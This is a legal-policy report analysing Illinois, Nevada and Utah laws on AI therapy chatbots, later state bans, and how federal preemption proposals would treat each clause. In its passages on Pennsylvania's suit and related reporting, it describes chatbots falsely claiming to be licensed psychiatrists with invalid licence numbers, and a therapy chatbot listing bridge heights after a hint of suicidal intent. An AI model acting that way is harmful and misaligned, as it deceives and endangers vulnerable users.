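# State laws on AI therapy chatbots: are they licensing rules, and would they survive federal preemption?

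## What the Illinois, Nevada and Utah laws require

In 2025, Illinois, Nevada and Utah enacted three of the earliest US state laws on AI therapy chatbots. Illinois and Nevada barred AI systems from providing therapy, while Utah kept therapy chatbots legal and set conditions for the companies that supply them. More states have legislated since, and *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) counted seven bans by November 2026.

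Over the same period, parts of the federal government have tried to stop states from regulating AI. A provision in the 2025 federal budget bill would have suspended enforcement of state AI rules for ten years, but the Senate removed it. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to act against state AI laws. Defenders of the therapy laws reply that states have long reserved therapy for licensed people, that these laws apply the same rule to software, and that a federal override of AI regulation should therefore not apply to them. Each statute mixes several kinds of rule, and this argument may hold for some and not others, so it has to be tested clause by clause.

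### Licensing and preemption

Psychologists and clinical social workers in the United States need a state licence to practise. Illinois's *Clinical Psychologist Licensing Act* is a typical licensing law. It defines clinical psychology to include diagnosing and treating mental, emotional and behavioural disorders through psychotherapy, testing, hypnosis and other methods. It bars anyone without a licence from practising clinical psychology, and it bars businesses from offering psychological services unless everyone who provides them there is licensed.

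A licence holder's scope of practice is the set of acts the licence permits. An ordinary Illinois psychologist may not prescribe drugs, but one who completes extra medical training and obtains a second licence may prescribe some of them under a written agreement with a physician. The state licensing department enforces these rules and can suspend or revoke a licence, or fine the holder up to $10,000 per violation, for gross negligence or any of about two dozen other causes. Clergy acting as clergy and people who work in self-help groups need no licence, as long as they do not present themselves as psychologists.

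Preemption is the displacement of state law by valid federal law, under the clause of the US Constitution that makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) separates express preemption, where a federal statute or regulation explicitly displaces state law, from implied preemption. Courts find implied preemption when a state law conflicts with a federal one, or when Congress has taken over a whole subject. Both kinds require a federal law. Congress can pass one, but the president generally cannot override state law by order alone, as Bullock (2025) explains in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*. A federal regulation can also override state law, as Sehgal (2026) told Vermont legislators in *AI Executive Order Presentation*, but an agency needs authority from Congress to issue one.

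This report sorts the state rules into three types. A practice clause governs who may provide therapy, a tool clause governs how a licensed therapist may use AI, and a product clause governs what an AI company may sell or say.

### Illinois

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* took effect on August 1, 2025, the day Governor JB Pritzker signed it. Legislators had passed it unanimously, according to the Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation (IDFPR, 2025), which licenses therapists and enforces the Act.

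Section 20(a) is a practice clause. No individual or company may provide, advertise or offer therapy to the public in Illinois, "including through the use of Internet-based artificial intelligence", unless a licensed individual conducts it. The clause applies equally to unlicensed people and chatbots, but for a software company it has the effect of keeping a product off the market.

The clause's reach depends on the meaning of therapy, which the Illinois General Assembly defined as services "provided to diagnose, treat, or improve an individual's mental health or behavioral health". Because many things improve a person's mental health, this definition could cover a wide range of services. The definition of a licensed professional lists psychologists, social workers, counsellors, psychiatric nurses and several others, then adds anyone else whom the state authorises to provide therapy, "except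 for a physician". Read literally, the exclusion removes psychiatrists, who are physicians, from the only group that section 20(a) allows to conduct therapy. The drafters can hardly have intended this, and probably meant to leave psychiatrists to the medical licensing law.

Section 20(b) is a tool clause. A licensed professional may not allow AI to:

- make independent therapeutic decisions;
- interact directly with clients in any form of therapeutic communication;
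- generate therapeutic recommendations or treatment plans without the professional's review and approval;
- detect emotions or mental states.

Only the rule on recommendations and treatment plans has an exception for human-reviewed output. The others are flat bans that apply even if the client consents. "Therapeutic communication" is defined broadly, as any spoken, written or non-verbal interaction in a clinical or professional setting that is meant to diagnose, treat or address a mental, emotional or behavioural concern. The listed examples include offering reassurance or empathy to someone in distress, so a therapist who gave clients a chatbot for comfort between sessions would break the rule.

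Section 15 still allows a therapist to use AI for administrative support, such as scheduling, billing and drafting messages about logistics. The therapist may also use it for what the Act calls supplementary support, which includes preparing therapy notes, organising referrals, and analysing anonymised data to track a client's progress, subject to a professional's review. The therapist remains fully responsible for whatever the system produces. Before using AI on a recorded or transcribed session, the therapist must tell the client in writing that AI will be used and for what purpose, and must obtain consent, which the client can withdraw. Ticking a box on general terms of use does not count as consent.

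The Act exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help materials, but a software company can realistically use only the self-help exemption. Religious counselling has to come from clergy or other religious leaders, and peer support has to come from "individuals with lived experience" of mental illness or addiction, which no chatbot has. The self-help exemption covers materials and educational resources that are open to the public and "do not purport to offer therapy or psychotherapy services".

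IDFPR can investigate any suspected violation and, after a hearing, impose a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation. It sets the amount based on the degree of harm and the circumstances of the violation.

### Nevada

The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025), or AB 406, has applied since July 1, 2025. It mostly regulates companies. Section 7 has two clauses on products, which apply to anyone who operates or provides an AI system.

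Section 7(1) bars a provider from stating or implying that its system can deliver professional mental or behavioural health care, that users can obtain such care by talking to it, or that the system or any avatar within it is a therapist, counsellor, psychiatrist or doctor. The provider is also responsible when the system itself makes such claims to users, but only if the provider "knowingly" caused or programmed it to do so.

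Section 7(2) bars a provider from making available in Nevada a system that is "specifically programmed" to provide a service or experience that would be professional care if a natural person provided it. This ties the ban to the state's licensing laws, because professional care means diagnosing, treating or preventing mental illness and emotional or behavioural disorders in the way that licensed providers typically do within their scope of practice. The definition is narrower than the one in Illinois, which also covers services that merely "improve" mental health.

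Section 7(6) exempts advertisements and statements for self-help products that do not purport to offer professional care. The exemption does not mention supplying the product, so a company could lawfully advertise a self-help chatbot and still face a charge that it had specifically programmed the chatbot to do a therapist's work.

Section 7(3) bars people without a valid state credential from using the title of therapist, psychotherapist or counsellor, or otherwise claiming to be qualified to give professional care. This is the closest thing to a practice clause in AB 406, but it restricts what people claim, while Nevada's existing licensing laws ban unlicensed practice. Breaking any of these three rules carries a civil penalty of up to $15,000, which the state's Division of Public and Behavioral Health must sue to recover.

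Section 8 of Nevada's law bars licensed providers from using AI "in connection with providing professional mental and behavioral health care directly to a patient". They may use it for administrative support, such as scheduling, billing, managing records and organising session notes, but they must themselves check the accuracy of any records and notes it compiles or generates. The section covers trainees and also psychiatrists, whom the Illinois law leaves out. A provider who violates section 8 does not face the $15,000 penalty but commits unprofessional conduct and is subject to discipline by the board that issued the licence.

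Section 2 bars public schools from using AI to perform the mental health duties of a school counsellor, psychologist or social worker. Those employees may still use AI for paperwork, or under a policy that the Department of Education must write. The policy must include a method for checking how accurate and effective the software is.

### Utah

The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025), known as HB 452 and in force since May 7, 2025, permits companies to supply mental health chatbots and regulates how they do it. Its main provisions all regulate the product, and the state's Division of Consumer Protection enforces them.

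To count as a "mental health chatbot," software must use generative AI to hold conversations similar to the confidential ones a person would have with a licensed therapist. In addition, either the supplier must represent or a reasonable person must believe that it can provide therapy or help a user manage or treat a mental health condition. The definition excludes software that only plays scripted exercises, such as guided meditations, and software that only matches people with human therapists.

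The chatbot must clearly disclose that it is AI and not a human before a user first gets access, at the start of any interaction after seven days without use, and whenever the user asks whether AI is involved.

Suppliers may not sell or share what users type or their identifiable health information. Exceptions allow suppliers to share health information with a health care provider if the user consents, with the user's health plan if the user requests it, and with contractors who need it to make the chatbot work. A supplier whose chatbot runs on another company's model has to send that company every message. Because the contractor exception doesn't mention user input, the supplier has clear permission to do this only for messages that count as health information.

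The chatbot may advertise a product in conversation only if it labels the advertisement and discloses any sponsorship. Suppliers may not use a person's messages to choose or tailor advertisements, with a narrow exception for advertising the chatbot itself. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $2,500, and a court can also order the supplier to hand over money it made by breaking the rules.

HB 452 also added a section to Utah's licensing code, and this part is easy to misread. It creates an affirmative defence, meaning a set of facts that defeats liability if the defendant proves them, even where the accusation is otherwise sound. To earn it, a supplier must write a safety policy, file it with the state's Division of Professional Licensing, follow it, and keep records of the underlying AI models and training data. The policy must describe, among other things, how the supplier:

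- involves licensed therapists in development and review;
- tests that the chatbot's output poses no greater risk to a user than therapy with a licensed therapist would;
- responds in real time to an acute risk of physical harm;
- puts users' safety ahead of engagement and profit.

Filing is voluntary. A supplier who skips it breaks no rule and simply goes without the defence.

The defence applies only to charges under two subsections of section 58-1-501 of the Utah Code, *Unlawful and unprofessional conduct*. Subsection (2) covers misconduct by people who hold or seek a licence, so it will rarely apply to a software company. Subsection (1) applies to "any person" and prohibits practising a licensed profession without a licence, or representing oneself as practising it. When the licensing division brings a civil or administrative case, liability is strict, so it need not prove intent or carelessness.

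Utah therefore has a practice clause in its older licensing code, and HB 452 leaves it in place. The Utah Legislature specified that the defence neither stops the division from suing a chatbot's supplier nor recognises a chatbot as a licensed therapist. A defence to unlicensed practice would be pointless if legislators had thought no supplier could face the charge. They did not settle when a chatbot practises therapy. The Utah Code defines that practice as "the treatment or prevention of mental illness, whether in person or remotely", and a court would have to decide whether software, or the company behind it, does this. The defence does not protect a supplier from fines for breaking HB 452's own rules on disclosure, data and advertising, or from a negligence suit by an injured user.

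### Three uses of AI under the three laws

One use of AI (A) is an app sold to the public as an AI therapist. In another (B), someone tells a general-purpose assistant that they are depressed and asks for help. In a third (C), a licensed psychologist uses software to infer a client's emotions from their face and voice during a session.

| Use | Illinois | Nevada | Utah |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: app sold as an AI therapist | Barred | Barred | Legal under HB 452 on conditions; a charge of unlicensed practice is possible |
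| B: general assistant, user describes depression | Unclear | Probably legal | Legal under HB 452; unclear whether its conditions apply |
| C: psychologist's emotion-reading software | Barred | Barred on the text | HB 452 does not apply |

Illinois clearly prohibits Use A, because the company offers therapy and no licensed individual conducts it. Hiring a psychologist to supervise would not make the app legal, since supervising a chatbot is hardly conducting the therapy. If a psychologist adopted the chatbot as part of a practice, the ban on AI communicating therapeutically with clients would apply. In Nevada, the company violates section 7 twice, by calling the system a therapist and by building it to act as one. In Utah, it may sell the app if it follows the rules on disclosure, data and advertising, but calling the app a "therapist" could lead to a charge of unlicensed practice, and a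 prudent supplier would file the policy.

If the company then renamed the app a "wellness companion" and changed nothing else, Nevada's rule on claims might no longer apply, but its rule on specifically programmed systems still would. In Illinois, the company would claim the self-help exemption, but the Act does not specify whether a responsive, personal conversation counts as "materials". Utah's definition would still apply if a reasonable person would believe the app can help with a mental health condition.

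The definitions are harder to apply to use B. An Illinois court could hold that a general assistant is not a service "provided to" treat or improve mental health, since people also use it for things like recipes and tax questions. That seems the better reading where the assistant offers general information and suggests seeing a professional. It is less convincing if the assistant leads the user through weeks of structured treatment exercises, which looks like therapy in any ordinary sense of the word. IDFPR, the department that enforces the Act, describes it broadly in *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025) as prohibiting "anyone from using AI to provide mental health and therapeutic decision-making".

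Nevada's product ban probably doesn't cover a general assistant, because of the words "specifically programmed". It is less clear whether the ban covers an assistant whose developer worked with clinicians to train it to respond well to people in distress. A court might call that training specific programming, in which case the safety work would increase the company's legal risk. If a user asks the assistant to play a therapist and it introduces itself as one, the company is liable only if it knowingly caused or programmed the assistant to do so. AB 406 leaves unclear whether knowing that users make such requests is enough.

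Utah's definition may reach use B more easily than Nevada's, because it depends on what a reasonable person would believe rather than on what the developer built the system for. Many people would believe that a capable assistant can help someone manage depression. If a court agreed, the company would have to make all the required disclosures and follow all the data limits for its Utah users, at least when they talk about their mental health. Even if HB 452 does not apply, another 2025 Utah law requires a business that uses generative AI with consumers to disclose this when someone clearly asks (Gluck, *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation*).

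In use C the psychologist holds a licence, so this use does not violate the practice clauses. The Illinois tool clause forbids the software outright, even with the client's consent. It is unclear what counts as detection. Illinois therapists may use AI to track a client's progress from anonymised data, and it is hard to see how software could do this without inferring something about mental states. A note-taking tool that recorded "client became tearful" would raise the same difficulty. The clause binds only the licensee, so a company that sells the software to psychologists does not violate it.

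Nevada's section 8 supports the same reading, since using AI to read a client's emotions during a session is surely use "in connection with" direct care and is not administrative. Yet the Nevada chapter of the National Association of Social Workers, which lobbied for the bill, has given its members looser guidance. Its page *AI regulation in Nevada* reserves therapy, assessment and diagnosis for licensed humans, but adds that the rule "does not prohibit you from utilizing AI tools to assist you in these tasks". That is hard to reconcile with the statute, and later on the same page the association limits AI to administrative and research purposes. Social workers who relied on the looser sentence would risk their licences.

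Neither HB 452 nor Utah's separate rule that licensed workers must disclose high-risk interactions with generative AI covers use C, because the software holds no conversation with the client. Utah does offer therapists advice in a guidance letter, which is 54 pages long according to the Kansas Behavioral Sciences Regulatory Board. CLEAR's *Utah issues guidelines on AI in mental health care* lists informed consent, strong data privacy and regular monitoring of AI outputs among its recommendations. A psychologist who ignored this advice and relied blindly on the software could still face discipline under the Utah Code's provisions on gross negligence and practising beyond one's competence, which apply with or without AI.

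## Are these licensing rules or AI regulation?

The Illinois General Assembly wrote in the Act's purpose clause that it wanted qualified, licensed or certified professionals to deliver therapy, and consumers to be protected from "unlicensed or unqualified providers, including unregulated artificial intelligence systems". On this view, a chatbot is another unqualified provider, like an untrained person who opens a therapy office. When the governor signed the Act, Mario Treto Jr., who heads the state's licensing department (IDFPR), said in the department's press release that people deserve care from "real, qualified professionals and not computer programs". IDFPR enforces the Act, and the maximum fine is the same as the one a psychologist faces for misconduct.

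The practice clause in section 20(a) fits the view that these are licensing rules, since it would apply to an unlicensed life coach who offers to treat depression as well as to a chatbot company. A legislature that only wanted to stop AI therapy could have written a much narrower clause.

Nevada's product ban also depends on licensing rules, but through the words "if provided by a natural person". A court has to ask whether what the software does would be the work of a licensed provider if a person did it. If Nevada let unlicensed people offer some kind of counselling, the ban would probably no longer cover software that offers it.

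The professions also treat these laws as their own. The Nevada chapter of the National Association of Social Workers helped draft AB 406 and describes therapy as "a professional relationship, not a product". Professional bodies often campaign for laws that reserve work for their members, so the chapter's support is some evidence that AB 406 is that kind of law. It is weaker evidence that the law is good, since the chapter's members stand to gain from it.

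IDFPR's release and the association's page both argue only that AI therapy is unqualified practice, and neither mentions federal preemption. Their argument supports protecting a clause from preemption only if the clause is actually a licensing rule.

### Objections to the label

A person without a license can usually get one by earning a degree, completing supervised hours and passing an exam. Software cannot, however good it becomes, which makes the rule look like a ban on a technology. Defenders can reply that a corporation cannot take the psychology exam either and has to work through licensed people.

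This reply works for section 20(a) alone, but less well for the Act as a whole. The tool clause goes further than ordinary licensing law. A clinic can comply by hiring psychologists, but a chatbot company can't, because the clause would stop those psychologists from letting the chatbot treat clients.

During the hearings on Nevada's AB 406, Tom Clark of the Nevada Association of School Boards suggested an exception for technology that a federal regulator had found safe. The bill's sponsor considered the idea "not friendly" and the committee left it out, according to the Reason Foundation's *Nevada's ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear*. If legislators had been worried only about unqualified care, accepting an official test of quality would have made sense. But approval of a product has never replaced a practitioner's licence. For example, the Food and Drug Administration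 (FDA) approves drugs, but states decide who may prescribe them.

The tool clauses raise a separate problem because they restrict people who already hold licences. That doesn't by itself make them AI regulation, since licensing laws routinely restrict what licensees may do, and Nevada enforces its tool clause in the traditional way, through discipline by the provider's own board. But the clauses are unusual because they forbid using a particular tool for work that is within the provider's scope of practice. An Illinois psychologist may judge a client's mood by watching the client's face or using a paper questionnaire, but not by using AI.

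Product clauses depend on how a company describes or programs a system. Rules on description are familiar from licensing law, since states have long punished people who falsely call themselves doctors or psychologists. Nevada's ban on presenting an AI system as a therapist extends that rule to AI. Rules on what a system is "specifically programmed" to do have no such precedent, because no licensing law applies to people based on what they were designed to do.

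Critics can also point to the motive behind the Illinois Act. IDFPR's press release credits it with "protecting the jobs" of the state's behavioural health providers, as well as protecting patients. That makes it harder to defend the Act purely as a safety measure, but it is little reason to stop calling it a licensing law, because economists have long complained that licensing shields existing practitioners from competition.

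### Whether the laws block useful treatment

The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, objects to Nevada's AB 406 mainly because, it argues, the law could deny residents "a new form of safe and effective treatment". It also argues that legislators heard only one side. Several social workers testified at a hearing on May 7, 2025, but the notable technology trade associations did not attend. State Senator Angela Taylor pointed out that AI might improve within six months, while the legislature might not return to the subject for two years.

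The foundation overstates the law's reach when it describes it as banning almost all uses of AI in behavioural health. Providers may still use AI for paperwork, and general assistants probably remain legal. The objection is also about whether the law is wise, not what kind of law it is. Every licensing rule reduces the supply of a service in the hope of improving its quality. Still, the shortage is real, with nearly a third of Californians living in areas with too few mental health providers, according to *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*, a release from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla in support of a similar bill.

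The foundation's main evidence is a Dartmouth College trial reported in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. They assigned some to four weeks with Therabot, a chatbot they had built for therapy, and the rest to a waiting list. Depression symptoms fell by an average of 51% among Therabot's users and anxiety symptoms by 31%, both more than on the waiting list. Users rated their bond with the chatbot about as highly as patients typically rate theirs with a human therapist. These are large effects, but outperforming a waiting list is easy, and no group in the trial saw a human therapist. Staff also monitored the conversations, which a company selling an app to millions of people might not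 do.

In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, Moore, Grabb, Agnew and colleagues (2025) tested general-purpose models and commercial therapy chatbots for failures by sending them messages that hinted at suicidal thoughts, delusions and other serious symptoms. The general-purpose models replied inappropriately about a fifth of the time. One message mentioned losing a job and then asked which bridges in New York were taller than 25 metres, and a commercial therapy chatbot gave the height of the Brooklyn Bridge's towers. These models are now old, and current ones may do considerably better.

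The two studies don't contradict each other, since one tested a purpose-built system under supervision and the other mostly tested systems that were neither purpose-built nor supervised. Illinois law treats both kinds of system the same when a company offers therapy. Nevada's ban on "specifically programmed" systems clearly covers a product like Therabot, but probably not a general assistant that nobody has tested as a treatment. A rule meant to ensure competence would more naturally cover the untested assistant and exempt the tested product.

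### Pennsylvania's suit against Character.AI

Pennsylvania has made the licensing argument without passing an AI therapy law. On May 1, 2026, it sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, where users create and talk to chatbot characters. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) has a single count, under the Medical Practice Act, a general licensing law decades older than these chatbots.

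A state investigator opened a free account, searched for "psychiatry" and chose a character named Emilie, whose profile read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." Users had already interacted with the character about 45,500 times. The investigator wrote that he felt sad, empty, tired and unmotivated. The chatbot brought up depression and offered to book an assessment. When he asked whether it could assess him for medication, it replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor". It then claimed to hold a Pennsylvania licence and gave an invalid licence number.

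The Medical Practice Act bars anyone but a medical doctor from practising medicine, purporting to practise it, or otherwise claiming to be authorised to do so. Pennsylvania invokes all three prohibitions, but its specific allegations concern the chatbot's use of the title of psychiatrist and a false licence number. A win would therefore show that an old licensing law can apply to a company whose chatbot claims to be a doctor. The court could rule for Pennsylvania without deciding whether a chatbot practises medicine when it discusses someone's depression and makes no claim to a licence. A win would therefore help defend Nevada's rule against presenting AI as a therapist much more than its ban on specifically programmed systems.

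Character.AI says that users create the characters, that the characters are fictional, and that every chat carries a disclaimer, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice* (2026). The first point may cause the state the most trouble. If a user wrote Emilie's profile, a court has to decide whether the company, the user or nobody has claimed to be a doctor. The disclaimers matter less if the law forbids the claim itself, whether or not anyone believes it. The Act also lets courts stop unlicensed practice without proof that it injured anyone.

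White (2026), in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*, reported that chatbots on five sites besides Character.AI, including Replika and Talkie, also gave false Pennsylvania medical licence numbers when prompted. On some of the sites, the reporter had to write a description to generate a doctor character, so those results don't show what an ordinary user would encounter without asking for a doctor.

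In *CFA Applauds Pennsylvania for Enforcing Their Unlawful Practice of Medicine Laws*, Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America supports the suit with a simple version of the licensing argument, that governments should enforce their laws "regardless of what technology is used to break them". Pennsylvania's Shapiro Administration has set up a 12-member task force to apply existing law both to chatbots that may be practising without a licence and to licensees who misuse companion chatbots. But it seems to accept that this approach has limits, because it has asked legislators for new statutes to provide other protections. One would make companies periodically remind users that they are not talking to a human. Utah's disclosure rules serve a similar purpose, and Pennsylvania evidently did not think its licensing laws already required such reminders.

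The case may never produce a clear answer because Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, citing "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). Two days later, a coalition of state attorneys general, including Pennsylvania's, told the bankruptcy court what conditions they would want any buyer to meet. These include removing characters that hold themselves out as therapists, doctors or attorneys, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

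Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the auction for the platform with a bid of over $32 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The bankruptcy court planned to consider the sale on December 7 and 8. Pennsylvania's suit appears to have produced no ruling by early December. Bankruptcy pauses most lawsuits against a company, but it generally does not stop a state from enforcing its regulatory laws, so the suit could continue. But an order against the old company would have less effect once a new one runs the platform.

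### The later laws and California's veto

Most states that have acted since 2025 have gone beyond their old licensing statutes. By Ruder's November 2026 count, Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont have joined Illinois and Nevada in banning AI therapy chatbots.

California nearly became the eighth. Senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 903 in January 2026 with a practice clause closely modelled on Illinois's, as the successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 903* (2026) show. The April 7 version had the same title as the Illinois Act, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 903 (Padilla)* (2026), but by then Padilla had replaced the practice clause with rules on how licensed professionals could use AI. Later amendments added a ban on advertising or purporting to offer psychotherapy through companion chatbots.

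The final bill was less restrictive for therapists than the Illinois Act. It would have let AI detect emotions or contribute to therapeutic decisions if a licensed professional reviewed and approved the result. For example, AI could have scored a mental health questionnaire while a professional interpreted the score, as Azra Bihorac explains in Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026). This is closer to ordinary licensing practice than a flat ban is, because it resembles how a professional supervises an assistant.

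California's SB 903 passed the Assembly 74 to 1 and the Senate 40 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 30, 2026. He signed two other bills, AB 1979 and SB 503, which Bihorac describes as leaving professional judgment with the clinician.

SB 903 also shows why a rule shouldn't be classified by its place in the statute book. The bill would have gone into the part of California's code that governs the healing arts, and licensing boards would have enforced it. Its sponsors included associations of psychologists and of marriage and family therapists (California Board of Behavioral Sciences, *Bill Analysis*, 2026). Yet it would also have restricted companies from training their models on data from psychotherapy, which has little to do with who may practise.

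The 2025 laws are just as mixed. Illinois placed its whole Act among its laws on professions and occupations, including the parts that single out AI. Nevada split AB 406 among three chapters of its code, on school staff, mental health and the healing arts. Utah put its chatbot rules in its commerce laws and only the affirmative defence in its licensing code. A law's placement is some evidence of what legislators intended, but a court would still have to read the clause.

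### Sorting the clauses

One way to sort the clauses is to remove every reference to AI and see what remains. A clause that still bars unlicensed people from doing a therapist's work, or claiming to do it, is a licensing rule. If nothing remains, the clause is mixed if it takes its content from licensing law or works through somebody's licence, and otherwise it is AI-specific.

| Clause | Type | Reason |
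|---|---|---|
| Illinois 20(a): only licensed people may conduct therapy | Licensing rule | Means the same without the words on AI |
| Nevada 7(3): people without credentials may not claim to be therapists | Licensing rule | Does not depend on AI |
| Illinois 20(b) and Nevada 8: limits on therapists' use of AI | Mixed | Bind licensees, but only when they use AI |
| Illinois 15: consent before AI is used on recorded sessions | Mixed | A professional duty that only AI triggers |
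| Nevada 7(1): no presenting AI as a therapist | Mixed | Extends an old rule on titles to AI companies |
| Nevada 7(2): no systems specifically programmed to give care | Mixed | Borrows the definition of care, but bans a product |
| Nevada 2: no AI doing school counsellors' mental health work | Mixed | Reserves the work of school professionals, but only against AI |
| Utah's affirmative defence | Mixed | Answers a licensing charge, but only for chatbot suppliers |
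| Utah's rules on disclosure, data and advertising | AI-specific | Apply to chatbot suppliers whoever may practise therapy |

Some of the mixed cases are closer to licensing rules than others. Nevada's rule on presenting AI as a therapist is close to a licensing rule, and Pennsylvania's suit rests on much the same idea without relying on an AI statute. Nevada's product ban is close to AI regulation, because a company can violate it by supplying a system that never claims to be a therapist and that no licensed person uses.

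Even section 20(a) of the Illinois Act is safe as a licensing rule only if the state enforces it as one. Its definition of therapy is broad enough to cover many unlicensed coaches and wellness advisers. If IDFPR pursued chatbot companies but not these people, the companies could argue that this general rule was, in practice, regulating AI.

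## How the laws would fare under a preemption act of Congress

A preemption act bans states from regulating certain things and usually lists exemptions. A clause in a state law is preempted only if the ban covers it and no exemption does. Congress has not passed such an act for AI, but three texts show what one might look like: the moratorium the House passed in 2025, the legislative framework the White House published in March 2026, and a June 2026 discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. All three exempt, in some form, "generally applicable" laws, which bind everyone who does a given activity, whether or not they use AI. Defenders of the therapy laws need their clauses to qualify as generally applicable.

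### The House moratorium

The House passed its budget bill 215 to 214 on May 22, 2025. Section 43201 would have barred states for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce, according to DLA Piper's *Ten-year moratorium on AI regulation proposed in US Congress* (2025). The bill defined an AI system as any "data system, hardware, tool, or utility" that runs even partly on AI. Its definition of automated decision systems included software that produces a score or classification to influence or replace a human decision.

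A chatbot sold as a therapist easily fits these definitions, and so does a program that detects a client's emotions. The ban therefore covered almost every clause that restricts AI in the three states' laws, and those clauses needed an exemption.

The *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* reproduces an exemption for laws that mainly "streamline licensing, permitting, routing, zoning, procurement, or reporting procedures" to speed the adoption of AI. It doesn't help Illinois or Nevada, because reserving therapy for licensed people hinders that adoption. The exemption also covers laws that remove legal obstacles to using AI, which fairly describes Utah's voluntary affirmative defence.

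The bill's exemption for generally applicable laws was narrower than it sounds. According to Goodwin's *House Passes 10-Year Federal Moratorium on State AI Regulation* (2025), such a law could impose a requirement on AI only if it applied "in the same manner" to non-AI systems that provide "comparable functions". The licensing argument makes a different comparison, between AI and unlicensed people.

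A program that delivers a course of therapy from a fixed script, without AI, shows how the House test applies to therapy. A company that offered this program as therapy in Illinois would violate section 20(a) because no licensed individual conducts the therapy, so the practice clause passes. The Illinois tool clause fails because it would let a psychologist give clients the scripted program between sessions but not a chatbot. Nevada's product clauses also fail because they bind only companies that supply AI. Utah's rules on disclosure, data and advertising fail most clearly because HB 452 expressly excludes software that only plays scripted exercises.

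The law firm Baker McKenzie read the House bill in much the same way. It thought the bill would spare technology-neutral laws, such as consumer protection and civil rights laws, but preempt requirements on the design, performance, data handling or documentation of AI systems.

Before the vote, the House added an exemption for state laws that impose criminal penalties, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. Many states make it a crime to practise a health profession without a licence, so prosecutors could have kept using those older laws against chatbot companies. The exemption would have done little to protect the Illinois Act or AB 406, which rely on civil penalties and professional discipline. A legislature might have kept a clause in force by making its violation a crime, but that would have run against the bill's purpose of relieving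 AI companies.

The moratorium would have paused enforcement of the state laws for ten years without repealing them. DLA Piper noted that it was unclear whether states could later investigate violations that occurred during the pause. A company that launched an AI therapist in Illinois during those years would therefore have taken some risk of later enforcement.

### Can a law that names AI be generally applicable?

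Illinois's practice clause mentions AI by name. A contributor to Tech Policy Press' *Expert perspectives on 10-year moratorium on enforcement of US state AI laws* defended the moratorium by arguing that the only test is whether a rule singles out AI, and that this is easy to determine. Under a strict version of that test, the clause might be preempted just because it mentions AI.

It would be strange to preempt the clause because it mentions AI, since it gives AI only as an example and would mean the same without the mention. The House text also made preemption depend on how a requirement applied to different systems, not on whether the law mentioned AI.

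A company would have a better argument by pointing to the rest of the Act. The moratorium exempted certain laws and regulations, and most of the Illinois Act is about AI. If "law" meant the whole Act, the practice clause could be preempted along with the tool clause. A court would probably consider each clause separately, since otherwise a state could lose an ordinary licensing rule merely by passing it in the same bill as something else. But nobody can be very confident about this. Bullock (2025), in *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, found very little agreement among experts on what "generally applicable" means in AI preemption. As a result, it is often impossible to say which laws a given proposal would exempt.

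### The Senate's changes and the 99-1 vote

The House had put the moratorium in a budget reconciliation bill, which can pass the Senate without the usual risk of a filibuster but is supposed to contain only budgetary measures. The Senate Commerce Committee's text of June 5, 2025, would have withheld federal broadband subsidies from states that chose to regulate AI, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025). Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the committee's chair, Senator Ted Cruz, first targeted a $42 billion broadband fund, while a later version put only a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure at stake. A funding condition gives states a choice, so Illinois could have kept enforcing its Act and given up the money.

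At the end of June, Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn agreed on a compromise that cut the pause to five years. The compromise listed laws on children's online safety and on artists' voices and likenesses as examples of generally applicable laws. It also required that exempt laws not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI.

Supporters and critics disagreed about what this condition would do. The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* treated the new text as only naming some laws that the moratorium already spared. Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, argued that the text would probably fail to protect even the laws it named. Their example was Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects recording artists and places almost all of its burden on AI companies. They also expected that companies could sue to block enforcement.

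Arnold and Bullock's reading seems closer to the text, and it would have put section 20(a) in doubt. A chatbot's maker could have argued that the burden was disproportionate because software can never get a licence, and Illinois would have replied that no company can get one either.

The question never reached a court. Blackburn backed out of the compromise and joined Democrats on an amendment to remove the moratorium, which the Senate adopted 99-1, according to IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*. The margin exaggerates how unpopular the idea was, since the compromise had momentum until Blackburn left it.

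### The White House framework of March 2026

The executive order of December 2025 called for a legislative recommendation, and the White House released one, the *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, on March 20, 2026. The framework is four pages of recommendations, not a bill, so applying it to particular clauses of the state laws involves some guesswork about how Congress would draft the statute.

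The White House wants Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". States would keep their power to enforce "laws of general applicability" against AI developers and users, including laws that prevent fraud or protect children and consumers. But states could not unduly burden the use of AI for an activity that would be "lawful if performed without AI".

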